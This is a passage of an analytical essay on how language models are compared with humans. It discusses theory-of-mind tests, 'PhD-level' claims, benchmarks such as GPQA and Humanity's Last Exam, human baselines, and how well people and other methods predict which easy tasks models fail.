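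The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested whether small changes to the stories would confuse a model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the bag of popcorn is transparent, so the character can see inside. GPT-3.5 often passed the original and failed the altered version. Kosinski replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to estimate how often the model fails. He adds that the model may not have understood transparency, much as a poor child may fail an intelligence test item because it mentions a regatta.

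That argument is a fair defence of the possibility that the model can track beliefs, but it doesn't support the age comparison. A seven-year-old who passes the original task also knows that people can see into a transparent bag. If the model doesn't, saying it has the ability of a seven-year-old leads us to expect something it can't do.

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task and arranged some of the tasks in the order children master them. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a late task about hidden emotions, but 62% on an earlier one about whether someone knows a thing, given whether they have seen it. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small older model, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on the tasks in the order children master them.

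No single age could describe results like these. They are weaker evidence that the order of difficulty is reversed, because no children took these versions. Psychologists often run the originals with real objects or pictures, but Tong and colleagues turned them into written questions with four options. Qwen's 5% is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something in the questions consistently led it to a wrong answer.

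### From toddler to PhD

Comparisons with school and university students are usually not based on any test. In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said at Dartmouth College that GPT-3 was at the level of a toddler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high school student, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar comparison in his essay *Situational Awareness*. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes a different account, given by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025.

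| Model | Murati | Aschenbrenner | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | | Preschooler | |
| GPT-3 | Toddler | | High school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high school student | Smart high school student | College student |
| GPT-5 | | | PhD-level expert |

Two leaders of the same company thus compared GPT-3 to people more than ten years apart in age. Altman was describing how the models "sort of felt" to talk to, and Murati may have meant little more. These comparisons are harmless as impressions, but Aschenbrenner used his to make a forecast. He expected that by 2027 there would be another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high school student, and he considered it plausible that this would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

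Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high school student a leap of faith and describes it as the baseline for Aschenbrenner's argument. Thurstone's criticism also applies, because ages and school grades don't measure equal steps in ability, and average ability stops rising with age in early adulthood. Nobody knows, therefore, where another jump of the same size would end.

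The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on these labels. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly tenfold a year together. Those trends can support a forecast of rapid progress, but the school labels are a poor guide to which abilities that progress will bring.

The claims about PhDs also became broader. Murati predicted PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks", and both The Decoder and Dartmouth's own account, Golec (2024), *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, report that limit. At the launch of GPT-5, Altman spoke of "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* (2025).

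No person fits Altman's description, because a PhD certifies expertise in one narrow field. A chemist with a doctorate may know little physics and no law. Calling a model "PhD-level" therefore understates how broad its knowledge is. It can also overstate what the model can do with that knowledge, since people earn doctorates by completing long research projects, not by answering questions.

### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

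One earlier PhD claim was based on an actual test. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, where "Google-proof" means that a web search isn't enough to find the answer. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, while o1 got 77.3% on a single try.

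OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that someone with a PhD would be expected to solve. The results support this caution. The model scored 92.8% in physics but 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so a chemist who relied on the overall score would have expected too much of it.

GPQA doesn't test whether a solver can choose a worthwhile problem, run an experiment or notice that the data are wrong. High scores on it also make it hard to tell strong models apart, which is one reason researchers have built harder exams.

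Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known of these, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. Every question has a short answer that can be checked, and the exam allowed no open-ended questions.

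Before submitting a question, contributors tried it on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and human reviewers then chose the best. This selection partly explains the low early scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. The scores therefore could not show how the models compared with experts on academic questions in general.

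Scores have since risen a great deal. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined set of 1,000 questions (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*).

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, so even if it solved every mathematics problem, it must have solved at least 56% of the other questions. No person has specialist knowledge that broad. The exam's makers write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research independently or is an AGI. Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short of the employee standard in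 Epoch AI's test of real work.

### Four meanings of "human-level overall"

A claim that a model is human-level overall could mean that its average score matches a person's, that it matches people on most tasks, that it matches them even on its worst task, or that it could replace a worker. The same model can be human-level in some of these senses but not others.

Suppose a job has two types of task. A person does 95% of the first type correctly and 40% of the second, while a model does 70% of the first and 95% of the second. If w is the share of tasks that belong to the first type, their overall scores are:

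Person: 95w + 40(1 − w)

Model: 70w + 95(1 − w)

These are equal when w is 55/80, or about 69%. The table shows how the result changes with the mix.

| Share of tasks of the first type | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54% | 89% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| 69% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 72.5% |

The model has the higher average unless the first type makes up more than about 69% of the work. Neither solver changes from row to row, so an average reported without its weights can't show which is better.

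Test makers often set the weights by accident. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used exam covering many subjects, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A model that did 10 percentage points better than another in law and 50 points worse in chemistry would still get about 25 more of these questions right, though few people would call it the more capable model.

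Counting the share of tasks on which a model matches people avoids averaging very different scores, but the result still depends on how we divide the work into types of task. In the example, the model matches the person only on the second of the two types. If we split that type into three, the model matches the person on three types out of four.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 with reasoning was comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases, on tasks from over 40 occupations. This is more informative than "PhD-level", but it fits two situations that an employer would need to tell apart. GPT-5 might have had an even chance of matching the expert on every task, or it might have matched experts on nearly all tasks in half the occupations and on almost none in the rest.

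The strictest meaning of "human-level" requires a model to match people at everything. The commentary *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* defines AGI as a machine at least as good as a human "in every aspect", including physical work. By that standard the model in our example isn't human-level, because it does worse than the person on the first type. But the person doesn't match the model at everything either, and the model's lowest score is 70%, compared with 40% for the person.

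Using "human-level" to mean matching people at every skill is useful where one weak skill can ruin the result, as when a self-driving car fails to see pedestrians. As a definition of human-level intelligence, it is too demanding to be informative, since a model could surpass every scientist and still not qualify because it can't fold a shirt.

Replacing a worker is closer to what most people care about. Value the Markets' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* describes AGI as technology supposed to surpass humans at economically valuable work. But a worker's results depend on several tasks together. Suppose every client needs one task of each type, and success on one doesn't affect success on the other. The person gets both right for 38% of clients, and the model for 66.5%. If the person does the first task and the model the second, they get both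 right for about 90%, so replacing the person entirely would be a mistake.

Jobs also include work that tests tend to leave out, such as finding out what a client wants or noticing that the instructions are wrong. The most direct evidence that a model can replace a worker would come from letting it do the whole job for long enough to see rare failures.

### Which people?

Each of these comparisons also needs a human baseline, and changing the people can matter as much as changing the tasks. OpenAI's o1 announcement, for example, describes a version of o1 trained for programming contests. The model ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it competed against some of the world's best young programmers. In simulated contests from the site Codeforces, which has a much larger group of competitors, the same model did better than 93% of them. It would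 have ranked higher still among all adults, most of whom can't program.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. At the Olympiad, the model scored 213 points under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. On a 15-problem mathematics exam for talented high school students, o1 solved 11.1 problems on average with one try at each. It solved 13.9, which placed it among the top 500 US students, when it generated 1,000 answers to each problem and used a scoring program to choose between them.

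People's scores also depend on how they take the test. On image tests, people who can't zoom in may score far below the published human figure, so whether a model is above "human level" can depend on which human score it is compared with.

The right human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital deciding whether a model should check prescriptions should compare it with the pharmacists who check them now, working with their usual references and time limits. A random sample of adults would make almost any medical model look superhuman. The best specialists in each field would set a standard that no single employee meets.

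### When a label is good enough

The best argument for such labels is that they are short and often roughly right about progress. People who are good at one academic subject tend to be good at others, so a general label predicts a lot about a person. Models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others. Across the 11 models Kosinski tested, results on his two kinds of false-belief task had a correlation of 0.98. Exam questions that are harder for people also tend to be somewhat harder for models. Someone who hears that models have gone from high school level to PhD level on science exams correctly learns that they have become much better at such exams.

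But a correlation across models only concerns which models are better. GPT-4 was still 30 percentage points worse on one kind of false-belief task than on the other. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that rankings often stay the same on new versions of a test. But they point out that this stability depends on the models being trained on the same data, so a comparison between models and people may well not carry over to another task.

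A label is therefore safest when it applies to one kind of task and appears with the scores. A defensible claim would specify the model and its date, the tasks and how the testers chose them, the people the model was compared with, and the time, tools and number of attempts each side had. It would also give separate scores for each type of task, because an overall score can hide a weakness that matters to the user. OpenAI's 2024 claim about o1 comes fairly close, since it identifies the test and the kind of expert, reports results for each subject and limits the conclusion.

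*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 603,322 people and explains how it selected those people. It describes the comparison as purely descriptive and states that it does not assume measurement invariance or psychological equivalence between people and models. The study does not conclude that a model has a human personality if its scores fall within the human range.

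## Can people predict which tasks a model will fail?

Someone who hears that a model is at PhD level will expect it to add two numbers correctly. This kind of expectation is reasonable for people, because a student who can do calculus can almost always do arithmetic. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) tested whether it also holds for models, using pairs of problems in which one was harder than the other. GPT-4 did best, solving the easier problem in 92.2% of the cases where it solved the harder one, so the expectation failed about once in 13 cases.

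A model that solves hard items can still fail easy ones, even when people and the model agree completely about which items are harder. A model that solves 85% of the items people find hard and 98% of those they find easy still gets one easy item in 50 wrong. People can safely leave items unchecked only at difficulty levels where the model's success rate is close to 100%.

### Older models had almost no safe range

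In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a range in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five types of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within some distance of another, answering science questions, and rearranging information such as a schedule. Each item came in 15 wordings.

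The researchers scored each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely participants thought people were to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. The scores measure expectations rather than actual failure rates, but people use such expectations to decide whether to trust an answer.

Errors rose with expected difficulty, and the correlations were high for nearly every model and task. But almost no range of easy items was free of errors. The one exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. It almost never declined to answer, so users were rarely warned when a question was too hard for it.

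Some tasks at the lowest difficulty level were still hard for people. Naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto had a difficulty score of 92, and the city questions about less famous places scored higher. Short anagrams are therefore better evidence than these questions of whether models fail at tasks people find easy.

In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, and could say they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even on items they recognised as difficult. Model errors and participants' failures to spot them were both rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Sending hard items to a reviewer therefore helps only if the reviewer can tell whether an answer is right.

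### What later models show

The problems persisted in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València. Two 2025 papers tested newer models on well-known puzzles altered to make them trivial or change the answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* found that every model did significantly worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. *PHANTOM RECALL* tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the standard solution.

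The researchers designed these puzzles to trigger that mistake, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that the inference can fail when an easy item closely resembles a famous harder one.

Another condition is that easy items are rare in the training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards. But it failed on a board one move from solved, and assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Every training solution ended with nearly solved boards, but practically none started from one.

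Flawed test questions cause some apparent failures on ordinary questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous questions from simple benchmarks, which reduced the average number of errors per model on one benchmark from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Models made no mistakes on the easiest tenth of the Spanish health exam questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed some puzzles in *The Shared Word* that all three people solved. A safe range of difficulty can therefore exist for one kind of item but not another, so people need to test each kind separately.

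### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, and seeing a wrong answer was more likely to change it than seeing a right one.

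These inferences can make a more capable model less reliable in use. In one of their examples, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If people use the first only for arithmetic and the second equally for all three subjects, the first is always right and the second is right two-thirds of the time.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to estimate people's expectations, then compared these with the answers of eight models. The score for each answer is:

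score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's estimated confidence, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 suits someone who uses a model when its chance of being right is above 50%, and an α of 99 suits someone who requires 99%. On average scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4 was highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) and Alpaca, a small early model, was lowest (0.466). At 99% they swapped places, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

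The reversal does appear in the data, but it is small. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. Their confidence on those questions would have been a little over 60% for both models. The scaling also removes the effect of how many mistakes each model makes, so the score doesn't reflect that GPT-4 made far fewer. The result shows that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than a weak model's, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was riskier to use.

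Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to find the same tasks hard that people do. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to how many people failed. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that were harder for people, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as strongly as their predictions about a person. In another experiment, people solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. After 60 rounds of choosing between a person and the AI and seeing the result, 34% of participants still gave the AI both kinds of problem. This share fell to 15% when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" without a name or a typing effect. The researchers chose the problems to make overuse of the AI likely, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary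 use.

A more recent experiment found that people were less sensitive to difficulty. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make errors on either simple or complex diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, which is not a significant difference. But two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the experiment can't rule out a difficulty effect of about that size.

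People also carry expectations between unrelated tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that a belief 10 points higher after one task raised the starting expectation for the next by 3 to 4 points.

Simple attempts to improve people's predictions have done little. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), reading GPT-4's explanations raised 28 participants' confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), lessons on a model's typical failures sometimes backfired. On one set of questions about moral scenarios, users predicted 16 failures before the lessons and 3 afterwards, perhaps because they had learned that models answer sociology questions well and confused the two kinds of question.

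### Models' own ratings of difficulty

Models' own difficulty ratings can be a poor guide to which problems they will fail. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of typically 37 words. The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59%. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. These ratings correlated only weakly (−0.185) with success on the problems without the passage.

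The table divides the problems into four groups by each model's own rating. The relative loss is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy without the passage.

| Model's rating | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Drop in points | Relative loss | Never solved without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% | 12.8% |
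| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% | 42.3% |

The irrelevant passage hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy, partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse on it. The relative loss, which partly corrects for this, falls from 26% to 16% as rated difficulty rises, a much smaller difference than in the loss measured in points. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the link between rating and loss was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

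Akimitsu says a human reviewer is least likely to check these easy-looking problems. That is plausible, but the experiment had no reviewers, and the models' ratings may differ from a person's. The wrong answers would be hard to spot anyway, because when models were asked to explain, their answers followed from their written reasoning about as often with the passage (85%) as without it (86%).

### Where to direct checking

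Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 2% of the 900 that look easy wrong, along with 15% of the 100 that look hard. That is 18 errors on the easy-looking questions and 15 on the hard-looking ones, so a reviewer who checks only the hard-looking questions will miss 18 of the 33 errors.

The hard-looking questions are still the best place to start, because a reviewer who checks 100 of them finds 15 errors, compared with 2 in 100 easy-looking questions chosen at random. The table's figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error. The last row shows a hypothetical predictor that picks out 100 easy-looking questions containing half of that group's errors.

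| Questions checked | Errors found, on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 6.6 | 26.4 |
| 100 hard-looking | 15 | 18 |
| 100 hard-looking and 100 random easy-looking | 17 | 16 |
| 100 hard-looking and 100 easy-looking chosen by the predictor | 24 | 9 |

The random checks find few errors, but they show roughly how often the model fails on questions nobody would otherwise check. A sample of 100 would miss all 18 errors about 12% of the time, so a sample with no errors isn't enough to show that those questions are safe.

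### Predictors that don't rely on human difficulty

Other models' failures may predict a model's failures better than people's failures do. The models that Tuck and Verma tested on word puzzles agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard at an average correlation of 0.46, higher than any model's agreement with people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first concerns whole puzzles and the second single words.

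*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compared ways of predicting which attempts by software-fixing agents fail. A difficulty score for each software issue, which used nothing from the attempt itself, ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a predictor that read the agent's work barely improved this. When both attempts were at the same issue, rankings based on which model made the attempt were right 72% of the time, and rankings based on the agent's work were right about 60% of the time.

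*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) predicts a model's success on questions with no past results, including new kinds of task. It rates what each question demands on 18 scales and uses the model's results on other rated questions. An easier method is to ask a language model whether a given AI system will pass. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), such forecasts had an average squared error of 0.199 on 39 cases, a modest improvement on the 0.250 from always saying 50%. Always forecasting the systems' overall pass rate of 73% would do about as well.

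Running a model several times on the same task helps when its errors vary, because disagreement between runs is a good reason to check the answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found low consistency even in recent models. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 paper on medical assessment with the same title as the earlier image study, found that several models did a task flawlessly on one run and failed it entirely on another.

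A model repeating its answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage caused more errors but barely changed how often a model repeated its answer, so many of the added errors were consistent. Rewording the prompt can expose some of these errors. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96% of the time but got all ten close variants right in only 88% of cases. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 40%. Asking a different model isn't a fully independent check, because *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

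A model's stated confidence is useful only if someone has tested it on similar work. If a model's stated confidence is 80% on every task and it gets 80% right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of less structured tasks for general assistants.

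A model's confidence in a single answer can be useful even when the probabilities it gives are inaccurate. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models were poor at judging their skill at a whole task, but were more accurate on the cases where they gave more extreme probabilities. Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, proposes making models decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold, chosen partly by how many easy questions they still get wrong. This is meant to create the safe range that Zhou and colleagues couldn't find.

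Human judgement of difficulty is still useful alongside these methods. *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings tracked models' accuracy at predicting the results of scientific experiments better than the models' own ratings did. The best predictor depends on the task, so it makes sense to compare predictors on a random sample of checked answers. Such a sample would probably have missed KataGo's weakness, which almost never appeared in ordinary games. Testers also have to search for failures deliberately when someone may choose inputs to make a model fail.
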